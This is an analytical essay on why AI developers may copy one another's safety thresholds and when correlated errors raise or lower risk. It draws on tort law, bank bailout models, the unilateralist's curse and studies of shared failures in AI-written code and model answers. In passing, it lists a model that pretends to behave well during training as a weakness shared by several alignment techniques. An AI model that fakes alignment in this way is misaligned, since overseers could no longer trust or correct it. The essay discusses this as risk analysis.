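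Suppose an accident would cost other people $1 billion. Customary safeguards leave a 4% chance of an accident, and stricter safeguards, which cost an extra $20 million, reduce it to 1%. The stricter safeguards are worth having because they prevent an expected $30 million of harm. Now suppose a developer with the stricter safeguards never has to pay damages, while one that followed custom has to pay after one accident in ten. Following custom then costs only $4 million in expected damages, so the developer saves $16 million by keeping the customary safeguards. It would switch only if following custom failed as a defence more than half the time.

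*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision, limited the defence of following common practice. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed storm warnings that would have led them to seek shelter. Suitable receivers were cheap, but tug owners did not generally supply them. Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the tugs' owner. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires.

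Hand also pointed out that there was no settled custom, since some tugs carried receivers and others did not. He reasoned that when some owners had thought the device necessary, a court could say that they were right and the rest too slack. One strict developer could therefore weaken every other developer's defence by showing that a better safeguard is available and affordable. Developers that want legal cover have reason to agree on a shared standard and to worry when a rival exceeds it.

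The defence is also weaker if a developer's own tests show that the customary threshold is too loose, because an injured person's lawyers can use the results to argue that the developer foresaw the harm. The developer could respond by tightening its threshold, but it could also avoid running tests that might produce such evidence.

American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their profession, which gives doctors a stronger legal reason to conform than tug owners had. This may be another reason surgeons followed their colleagues on tonsillectomy. If courts came to judge AI safety specialists the same way, shared thresholds would become more attractive.

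Legal cover matters only to a developer that expects to face successful lawsuits and can afford to pay the damages. A deployer whose agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account fits that description well, so it has good reason to ask what approval rules other firms use. A developer whose system causes a catastrophe fits it less well, because damages could exceed everything the developer owns, and beyond that point the strength of its defence doesn't change what it pays.

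### Protection in numbers

Banks may also have a reason to make the same mistakes, because governments have been more likely to support them when many are in trouble at once. *Cash-in-the-Market Pricing and Optimal Resolution of Bank Failures* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2006) cites a study of 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002. When a single bank failed, authorities usually looked for a private buyer and left shareholders with the losses. When a crisis affected the whole system, governments supported banks and rarely liquidated them.

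They explain the difference with a model of a regulator, several banks and some outside investors. If a few banks fail, the survivors buy them at full value. As more banks fail, there are more to sell and fewer survivors with cash, so prices fall until outsiders, who run banks less well, start to buy. The regulator then prefers to rescue some of the failed banks and leave their owners in charge.

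The banks anticipate this when they decide whether to lend to the same industry or to different ones. Lending to different industries gives a bank the chance to buy failed rivals cheaply if it alone survives, while lending to the same industry makes it more likely to be rescued if it fails. With two banks, they choose the same industry if a rescue is worth more to a failed bank than a cheap purchase is to a survivor. The regulator can make a rescue less attractive by taking a large share of the rescued bank, but owners left with too small a share have little incentive to run it well.

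For AI developers, the equivalent of a rescue would be a regulator's decision to let them carry on. In a hypothetical example, two developers can set their limits independently or share one, and any limit has a 20% chance of being too loose. If neither developer's limit is too loose, each earns 100. If only one developer's limit is too loose, the regulator halts that developer and it earns nothing, while its rival wins some of its customers and earns 130. If both limits are too loose, the regulator lets both developers continue under temporary restrictions, and each earns 60.

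| Which limit is too loose | Developer's earnings | Probability with independent limits | Probability with a shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 64% | 80% |
| Only its own | 0 | 16% | 0% |
| Only its rival's | 130 | 16% | 0% |
| Both | 60 | 4% | 20% |
| **Average earnings** | | **87.2** | **92.0** |

Sharing a limit raises each developer's average earnings by 4.8, so developers have a reason to share one even if they don't believe it is any better. Sharing also makes it five times as likely that both limits are too loose. If the regulator would reliably halt both developers, average earnings would be 84.8 with independent limits and 80 with a shared one, so the developers would prefer independent limits.

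Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, found a similar effect on how much risk banks take. In their model, banks that borrow heavily for short periods can expand faster but may run out of cash in a crisis. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates across the whole economy. Much of the economic cost is the same whether the cut saves one bank or a hundred, so the central bank acts only when enough banks are in trouble. A bank that gambles alone therefore gets no help. Farhi and Tirole conclude that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles", because the banks that gamble together can count on rescue and a careful bank gives up profit.

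The same reasoning could produce either careful or careless AI developers. Suppose a careful developer earns 80 whatever its rivals do. A careless one earns 100 unless a serious danger comes to light, which happens a quarter of the time. If only one developer was careless, the regulator then halts it and it earns nothing, so its average earnings are 75. If all of them were careless, the regulator lets them continue and each still earns 60, for an average of 90. A developer therefore earns more by matching its rivals, whether they are careful or careless.

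Breaking up large banks achieves nothing in Farhi and Tirole's model because the central bank responds to how many banks are in trouble, not how large each one is. By the same logic, AI developers that all took the same risk would still have an incentive to do so even if there were more of them.

### Could authorities halt every leading developer at once?

If the regulator halts only one developer, that developer's customers can move to its rivals, much as surviving banks take over a failed one. Each additional halt leaves more customers needing a replacement and fewer companies to serve them. If the regulator halted all the leading developers, hospitals, software firms and government agencies might lose services they depend on. The regulator might also worry that developers outside its jurisdiction could carry on.

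Authorities can halt a whole industry for a short time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American authorities grounded almost all civil flights for about two days. The danger was obvious, and people expected flights to resume. But a dispute over whether several companies' thresholds are too loose would probably be slower and harder to settle, and a halt might have no clear end.

A regulator's threat to stop training at every leading developer is more believable than a threat to switch off every widely used agent, because stopping new training runs leaves existing models in service and so inconveniences customers less. That would give developers and deployers a stronger incentive to share loose limits on what agents may do without approval than to share loose thresholds for automated research.

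The incentive also requires a regulator that would punish a developer that erred alone. Where frameworks are voluntary and no regulator is likely to halt anyone, developers gain no extra protection from making the same mistake as others. Giving a regulator the power to halt individual developers could therefore encourage them to share thresholds, unless they believed it would halt all of them.

### Why better information is not enough

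A modest public finding can end a cascade, but a manager protecting a reputation may need much stronger evidence to stop copying. Suppose that B's research contradicts A's and that a public study also goes against A. If B cared only about being right, it would abandon A's choice once A seemed more likely wrong than right. But if employers expect B to copy A and take any departure as a sign that B's research disagreed, B in the first example should keep copying until it is about 92% sure that A was wrong.

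Bikhchandani and Sharma nevertheless call reputational herds fragile, because these herds rest on the first manager's information and may break when someone else moves first. Devenow and Welch describe research by the economist Raghuram Rajan on New England banks that were slow to set aside money for bad loans, although their losses had been mounting for many quarters. When one bank did so, almost all the others followed immediately. An AI developer that admits a shared threshold is too loose may make the same admission easier for its rivals, even if they learn nothing new from it.

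Public evidence does more to weaken legal cover. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, proof that a better safeguard exists and is affordable gives a court grounds to reject industry custom as a defense. Developers will give such evidence less weight if they expect judges to defer to the industry.

Evidence about the right threshold does little to change developers' motive to copy each other for shared protection. The two developers in the payoff table already know that their limit has a one-in-five chance of being too loose, and they choose the same limit because of how the regulator will respond. Farhi and Tirole favour restricting banks' risks in advance. If regulation is costly, they would limit it to the institutions that authorities would be most tempted to rescue.

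Acharya and Yorulmazer propose helping surviving banks buy failed ones, which costs the regulator no more than a rescue and rewards banks for being different. For AI, that could mean making it easier for customers of a halted developer to switch, or helping its rivals get the computing power to serve them. If this raised the surviving developer's earnings in the table from 130 to 170, independent limits would yield an average of 93.6, more than the 92 from a shared limit. The remedy fails if every developer has made the same mistake, because none is left to take over the customers.

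## When correlated errors raise the risk and when they lower it

When AI developers copy one another's thresholds, mistakes happen less often but involve more developers at once. Whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on how many developers must be wrong for serious harm to occur.

### The trade-off in two formulas

Suppose that each of *n* developers sets a threshold too loosely with probability *q*. With probability *ρ* they all take the threshold from one source, which is as likely to be wrong as any one of them. Otherwise each relies on its own tests, which err independently. The probability that at least one threshold is too loose is then

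P(any) = *ρq* + (1 − *ρ*)[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

and the probability that all of them are too loose is

P(all) = *ρq* + (1 − *ρ*)*q*ⁿ

Both formulas start with *ρq*, the chance that the developers share a source and the source is wrong. The rest of each formula covers the case where they work independently. All *n* developers are then right with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so at least one is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and all are wrong with probability *q*ⁿ. In this model, *ρ* is also the ordinary correlation coefficient between any two developers' errors.

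With five developers and a *q* of 10%, moving from independent errors (*ρ* = 0) to fully shared ones (*ρ* = 1) cuts the chance that at least one threshold is too loose from 41% to 10%, but raises the chance that all five are too loose from 0.001% to 10%. Even a little copying (*ρ* = 0.1) raises the chance that all five are too loose to 1%, a thousand times higher than with independent errors, while lowering the chance that at least one is too loose only to 38%.

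Nuclear engineers have long worried about the same effect in backup equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as multiple component failures from shared root causes. If a plant has ten backup components that each fail once in 100 demands, and they fail independently, all ten will fail together about once in 10²⁰ demands. If only 1% of each component's failures come from a cause that disables them all, all ten will fail together about once in 10,000 demands.

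Whether copying helps or hurts depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. Suppose society loses *A* when at least one developer errs and a further *B* when all of them do. With five developers, moving from independent to fully shared errors lowers the expected loss by 31% of *A* and raises it by 10% of *B*, so copying helps overall if *B* is less than about 3.1 times *A*. The break-even ratio of *B* to *A* is exactly 1 with two developers and about 6 with twelve, because when errors are independent, at least one is more likely in a larger group. Both formulas are linear in *ρ*, so in this model, if some copying reduces the expected loss, full copying reduces it most.

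### How many failures a disaster takes

A classification from economics fits this problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that the amount of a public good can depend on the sum of contributions, on the smallest contribution or on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' combined effort. If the wall varies in height, the city's safety depends on the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

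Harm from agents that make payments mostly adds up across deployers. If five deployers each have a 10% chance of setting an approval limit too loosely, an average of 0.5 will be wrong, whether or not their errors are correlated. If they all copy the same limit, the average loss stays the same, but there is a 90% chance that none of them loses anything and a 10% chance that all five do. This concentration matters only if losses compound, for example because one bank must refund the customers of all five.

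In a weakest-link risk, the least careful developer determines the outcome. If one developer releases a model that helps people make a pathogen, in a form that anyone can copy, its rivals' strictness can't undo the release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a commercial version, in which one developer's carelessness devastates the whole industry by destroying public trust, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that if avoiding failure takes some caution, one developer is more likely to fail when there are more of them. For such hazards, the aim is to reduce P(any), the probability that at least one developer fails, and copying does reduce it.

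A careful developer can still protect people from some attacks after others have been careless. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that can release a new model to everyone at once or give it to defenders first, leaving attackers one generation behind. Across five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the effect on welfare depends on the gap in capability between defenders and attackers, not on how capable the models are. Holding a model back can therefore allow time to fix flaws, but only while no rival releases an equally capable model to everyone. A hazard that one careful developer can contain this year may become a weakest-link risk once rivals catch up.

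Between these extremes are hazards that require several failures. The following figures again assume five developers that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Developers that must be wrong before disaster follows | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 10% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 10% |
| At least four | 0.05% | 10% |
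| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

Sharing is safer only when a single failure is enough to cause disaster. If disaster takes two failures, independent errors are already slightly safer, and their advantage grows quickly as more failures are required. The number of required failures at which independence becomes safer depends on how often developers err. If each is wrong 20% of the time, sharing is also safer when two failures are needed (a 20% risk of disaster, against 26% with independent errors), but not when three are needed (20% against 6%).

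When thresholds err by being too strict, it usually helps if they differ between developers. If one developer wrongly refuses to help defenders find software flaws, the defenders can go to another, and they get no help only if every developer refuses.

### Thresholds on a scale

Many thresholds are levels rather than yes-or-no choices. Suppose five developers each try to set a threshold at the right level of capability but miss by a random amount, which follows a bell curve centred on zero. If their errors are independent, the loosest of the five thresholds will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too loose, even though no developer is biased towards looseness. With twelve developers, the average rises to 1.63.

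If any two developers' errors have correlation *r*, the loosest of five thresholds is on average 1.16 × √(1 − *r*) standard deviations above the right level. The average of the five thresholds typically misses the right level by √((1 + 4*r*)/5) standard deviations.

| Correlation between errors | Average looseness of the loosest threshold | Typical error of the average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 0.45 |
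| 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

(All figures are in standard deviations of one developer's error.)

Correlation keeps the loosest threshold closer to the others, but it also stops the thresholds' errors from cancelling out. This hurts anyone who uses the published thresholds to estimate the right level, such as a regulator or a new developer. Adding more thresholds helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of even a thousand thresholds would have a typical error about 0.71 times that of a single threshold.

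Sharing a threshold makes it less likely that any developer's threshold is far too loose, but more likely that every developer's is too loose. With independent errors, at least one of five developers sets its threshold more than two standard deviations too loose 11% of the time, compared with 2% when all five share a threshold. All five thresholds are too loose one time in 32 with independent errors, compared with half the time when they share one.

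### The case for sameness

The leading laboratories build AI with similar architectures, training data and training methods. If that recipe has a 10% chance of being catastrophically dangerous, four laboratories that all use it face a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each used a different recipe with an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 34%. A common recipe also lets safety researchers concentrate on one kind of system. Laboratories that keep their research secret may end up with different recipes and lose both advantages. The same argument applies to safety thresholds if one laboratory's failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

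*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this reasoning its best-known form. In one of its examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth overestimates the benefits and goes ahead. Nobody is selfish, and the nations' estimates need not be biased. The most optimistic nation decides for everyone, and in a large group the most optimistic member is usually too optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A real case occurred in 1859, when Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits imported to Australia, expecting them to do little harm.

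Their formula for the chance that somebody wrongly acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is P(any) with independent errors. If the true value of an initiative is one standard deviation below zero, a single decision-maker has a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four decision-makers and 58% with five.

Under the proposed remedy, the principle of conformity, people who could each impose an initiative on everyone should be less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They can share their evidence and reasoning, or correct for the likelihood that whoever wants to act is the most optimistic. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated benefit needed to justify action is zero for a lone decision-maker, 0.54 standard deviations when there are two decision-makers, and 1 when there are four. A developer could apply the principle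 without copying anyone, by making its threshold stricter than its own tests suggest.

People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since height is unrelated to optimism. With five decision-makers and the same bad initiative, this rule would cut the chance of a mistake from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would cut it to 3% if the voters' errors are independent.

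Copying a market leader is much like letting the tallest person in a group decide for everyone. It protects against the most reckless developer but ignores what the others know. A vote does far better because voters first form their own opinions, which herding developers don't do. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a strong reason for developers to act together but a weak reason for them to copy a leader.

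It is also unclear whether conformity has worked well in the past. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress began with mavericks, and that their principle might have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so biased against dissent that the curse offset that bias. Neither answer shows how strong the bias is among AI developers today.

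The dispute matters less for developers that want to be stricter than the rest. The curse arises when one party can impose its decision on everyone, as a developer can by releasing a dangerous model. A developer that tightens its own threshold leaves its rivals free to act as before, so the principle gives it no reason to reverse the change. Agreements that need everyone's consent have the opposite problem. If five developers must all agree to a pause, the one that most underestimates the danger can block the pause.

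### The case for variety

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes a conflict between what is safest for each bank and what is safest for the banking system. A bank that spreads its money over many assets is less likely to fail. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they are more likely to fail together, and a wave of failures does more damage than the same number at different times.

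A small example shows the conflict. Two banks can each lend to one or both of two industries. Each year, each industry independently has an 8% chance of moderate losses and a 2% chance of severe ones. A bank that lends to only one industry fails if that industry has any losses. A bank that lends equally to both survives moderate losses in one, but fails if both have moderate losses or either has severe ones.

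| Banks' lending | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each lends to a different industry | 10% | 1% |
| Both lend equally to both industries | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Each bank would prefer to lend to both industries, because doing so more than halves its risk. The regulator should prefer the banks to specialise if both failing costs more than five times as much as one failing. AI developers could face the same conflict over tests. If two testing methods miss different dangers, each developer does best by combining them, but developers that all combine them in the same way will miss the same dangers.

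Insurers may already make correlated errors. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) reports that three companies supply almost all the models that insurers use to estimate catastrophe losses, and that 41% of firms in a 2017 Bermuda survey relied solely on the largest supplier. The European Union requires insurers to use certified risk models, which may have encouraged this concentration.

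The three researchers simulated an industry in which firms used between one and four risk models. The models were equally accurate, but each underestimated the danger in a different region. They ran each version 400 times with the same catastrophes. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, but the number that bankrupted more than 10% of firms fell from 4,212 with one model to 1,561 with four, and the number of risks that no firm would insure fell by half.

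The simulation isolates the effect of correlation by holding accuracy constant, so it can't show whether variety is still worthwhile when some of the models are worse. It also counts bankruptcies, which the rest of an industry can absorb if they are few, whereas a developer's failure may be harder to absorb.

The closest analysis in AI safety, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), covers the techniques that make a model behave well, not the thresholds that trigger them. It starts from defence in depth, in which several layers of protection must all fail before an accident happens. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single layer would.

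They then judged seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to behave well during training. Three techniques that developers can adopt cheaply had almost the same weaknesses: training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The last two were vulnerable to the same six conditions, and the first to five of those six.

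Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique whose weaknesses differ from those of existing techniques to a more reliable one that shares them. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. If a new technique fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If the new technique instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one, the chance that both fail drops to 2%.

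Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own judgement, not on measured failure rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) does cite a measurement for AI-written programs, from an experiment in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. Research on correlated failures between AI systems remains thin. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) searched for papers connecting AI safety and AI ethics and found only six on the theme that includes such failures.

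Even if Dung and Mai are right about every technique, their argument supports variety within a developer more clearly than variety between developers. Layers in one system back each other up, so a disaster requires all of them to fail. One developer's safeguards back up another's only if they can detect or repair harm the other causes. For a weakest-link risk, the best arrangement could be for every developer to use the same set of safeguards, chosen to share as few weaknesses with each other as possible.

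### When copying changes the chance of error

The formulas assume that a shared threshold is as likely to be wrong as one that a developer sets alone, but in practice copying can make an error more or less likely. With five developers and a *q* of 10%, a shared threshold could be wrong up to 41% of the time before it increased the chance of at least one failure. To avoid increasing the chance that all five fail, it could be wrong no more than once in 100,000 times. Copying a mediocre leader could therefore still reduce a weakest-link risk, but copying even an excellent one is likely to increase a risk that depends on everyone being wrong.

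Developers can improve a shared threshold by pooling their evidence. If five developers run independent tests that are each wrong 10% of the time and then adopt the majority's answer, that answer is wrong 0.9% of the time. Pooling is easier if developers measure risk in comparable ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the need for more consistent criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem, partly because outsiders need to compare developers' decisions. Common units and definitions would help them do so while letting developers disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

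Copying does harm when it replaces testing. Varian shows that when everyone benefits from the same total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work, but still does too little because it ignores the benefit to the others. Suppose that doubling a testing budget halves the chance of a wrong threshold, and that a wrong threshold would harm five developers equally. A leader that considers only its own losses will spend 45% of what would be best for all five. If the best budget would leave a 10% chance of error, the leader's will leave a 22% chance.

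With weakest-link risks, by contrast, no developer gains from being more careful than the least careful one, so all of them will match it. Varian finds that they can settle at any level of effort from none up to the level that the least motivated developer would choose. Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about these risks, since each contributor knows that its own lapse would be decisive, and found free riding worse when only the largest contribution counts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about AI. In its model of a race between two firms, a disaster at either firm ruins both, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect either firm's decision about whether to wait. Both then deploy too early, even when they expect to lose by doing so.

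The table below compares these possibilities for five developers when the strict answer is right. It includes the informational cascade, where developers toss a coin when the evidence is balanced.

| How developers set the threshold | At least one is too loose | All five are too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own tests | 41% | 0.001% |
| Each tests, and sees earlier choices | 14.5% | 5.5% |
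| All copy one developer that tests as well as the rest | 10% | 10% |
| All copy one developer that tests too little | 22% | 22% |
| All test, then adopt the majority's answer | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Pooling works much better than either kind of copying, but developers get the full benefit only if they run their own tests before learning what the others found. Pooling is still about 900 times as likely as independent decisions to leave all five developers wrong at once. Where one careful developer could prevent a catastrophe, that may be a reason for at least one of them to keep a stricter threshold even if outvoted.

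## Experiments on copying and shared mistakes

Pooling developers' judgements works only if they judge the evidence for themselves and don't all make the same mistakes. Researchers have tested both conditions, though never on organisations setting limits for AI. Economists have studied copying by having people guess the contents of urns after hearing others' guesses. Software engineers and AI researchers have compared separately produced programs and models and found that their errors often coincide even without copying.

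### Whether people follow others too much

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the cascade model into a game. Participants drew privately from one of two urns without knowing which. They then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the first few predictions agreed.

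A run of identical choices is not necessarily a cascade, as Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise, because everyone in the run may have had evidence for the same choice. Experimenters can check this in a laboratory because they know what evidence each person drew, whereas an outsider who reads a dozen similar safety frameworks can't.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments. When the evidence favoured following others over their own draw, most participants stuck with their draw and lost money. The average participant abandoned their own draw only if the odds that it was misleading were more than two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

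Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that people have this bias but that Weizsäcker had overestimated it. He had calculated the odds partly from how often each urn and each kind of draw came up in the data, but the participants knew the true probabilities. By his method, even hypothetical players who had correct beliefs and only occasionally slipped looked biased. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true probabilities and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They estimated that the average participant switched to following others when the chance that their own draw was misleading reached 61%, compared with Weizsäcker's 68%. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have trusted their own draw, but only 60% of the time when they should have followed others.

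If AI developers weighed evidence this way, some cascades would never start. In the earlier example, developer C overrode its own tests because there was a 57% chance that permission was right. That chance would not have been enough for the average participant in these experiments.

Cascades would start later and be more reliable if developers needed stronger evidence to go against their own tests. Suppose that tests are 60% accurate and that developers follow their own tests when the evidence is balanced. Rational developers start a cascade once one answer leads by two, and the cascade is wrong 31% of the time. Developers who go against their own test only when the other answer is at least 61% likely to be right start a cascade at a lead of three, and it is wrong 23% of the time.

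In Anderson and Holt's game, nobody gained by agreeing with others. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded conformity, because people in some proceedings have reason to make their reports match. They observed substantial cascades. The situation of a developer worried about its reputation or legal defence is closer to the version that rewarded conformity, so the finding that people follow others too little may not apply to it.

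People who overweight their own evidence can still misread everyone else's. Correlation neglect means treating reports that share a source as independent. Eyster and Rabin's naive followers do this when they count every copy as a new finding. Suppose a developer reads three frameworks with the same limit. If each limit came from separate tests that were 70% accurate, the limit would have a 93% chance of being right. If two of the limits had been copied from the third, the chance would be only 70%. A contrary result from the developer's own test, also 70% accurate, would lower the 93% to 84% and the 70% to 50%. A developer who overlooked the copying would therefore dismiss a result that should have left the question open.

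Experiments by the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that many people neglect correlations of this kind. The urn experiments are less informative about this neglect, because a participant who trusts her own draw too much and also double-counts other people's predictions may look roughly rational on average.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers have tried to make programs more reliable by asking several teams to write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities, who did not communicate. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 trial cases, the programs ran on the same million random inputs. They failed together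 significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

Separate teams can make the same mistakes because some problems are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the mathematics, which comes from the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose that two developers test for dangerous capabilities in different ways, without copying each other. Each developer's tests miss 2% of the half that are easy to detect and 38% of the half that are hard, or 20% overall. Both developers miss the same capability 7.2% of the time, compared with 4% (20% of 20%) if their misses were statistically independent, because the misses are concentrated among the hard cases.

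In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They had 23 models, run through five coding tools, each try to write the program in three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any part of a program's output differed from a reference program's.

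There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own failure rate, there would have been about 115. Most programs never failed, but 21 failed at least once. Of the 210 possible pairs among those 21, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, including 87 pairs whose programs were written with different tools.

Most of the joint failures came from one error. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. A few others came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. Developers who separately interpret the same vague legal definition could likewise make the same mistake.

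Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote in each.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Majority votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Share with none | 56% | 68% |
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Maximum | 10,469 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence for voting, but most of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting one very bad program. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting also did little about the shared error. Groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, roughly as often as the faulty programs other than the worst one. If developers voted on a threshold, the vote would likewise protect them from one eccentric member but not from a mistake most had made.

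The experiment used a single specification and one program for each combination of model, tool and language, so the exact numbers could easily change. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of instruction. They tested whether two programs fail the same tests more often than their individual failure counts would suggest. If one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, they would share 1.2 failures on average by chance. Across all pairs, the overlap was about two standard deviations above chance.

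On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the overlap rose to 3.4 standard deviations above chance. This is discouraging for safety thresholds, which matter most when a model does something unusual. Asking models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, but using different models helped. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed overall, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, so these figures apply to problems of medium difficulty.

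### Models that choose the same wrong answer

AI models also agree on wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). On Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

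Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. But two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An outsider who counts companies may therefore overestimate the number of independent opinions.

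Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who have never met may fall for the same trick question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer, and counted only agreement beyond that estimate. Their measure still doesn't fully allow for questions that are hard for every model.

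Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which models would fail together from their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. If two models construct their answers in similar ways, a compression program can store the answers in less space together than separately. They measured this saving and subtracted the part they could reproduce with scrambled text, which reflects only length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose answers were less alike by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the average correlation between dissimilarity and shared errors was modest, at −0.22, and it weakened to −0.11 when they used a different method to control for similarity in meaning. Differences in the meaning of the answers poorly predicted whether two models would fail together.

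Choosing models for this kind of diversity reduced errors slightly. When models voted in groups of five, the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain was small partly because even models from 20 providers offered little diversity to choose from.

It is less clear whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, investigated this with a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply because both are right:

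similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. On four-option questions, two such models that are each right 80% of the time would agree 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is 0.31. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and identical models that are certain of their answers score 1. The measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

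Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. But when Nogueira and colleagues compared programs written by different models, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures than the weaker models' did. Perhaps strong models avoid the simple programming errors that weak ones share, but on multiple-choice tests they all get the same few misleading questions wrong. The two 2025 studies predate today's leading models, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

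### Many agents acting at once

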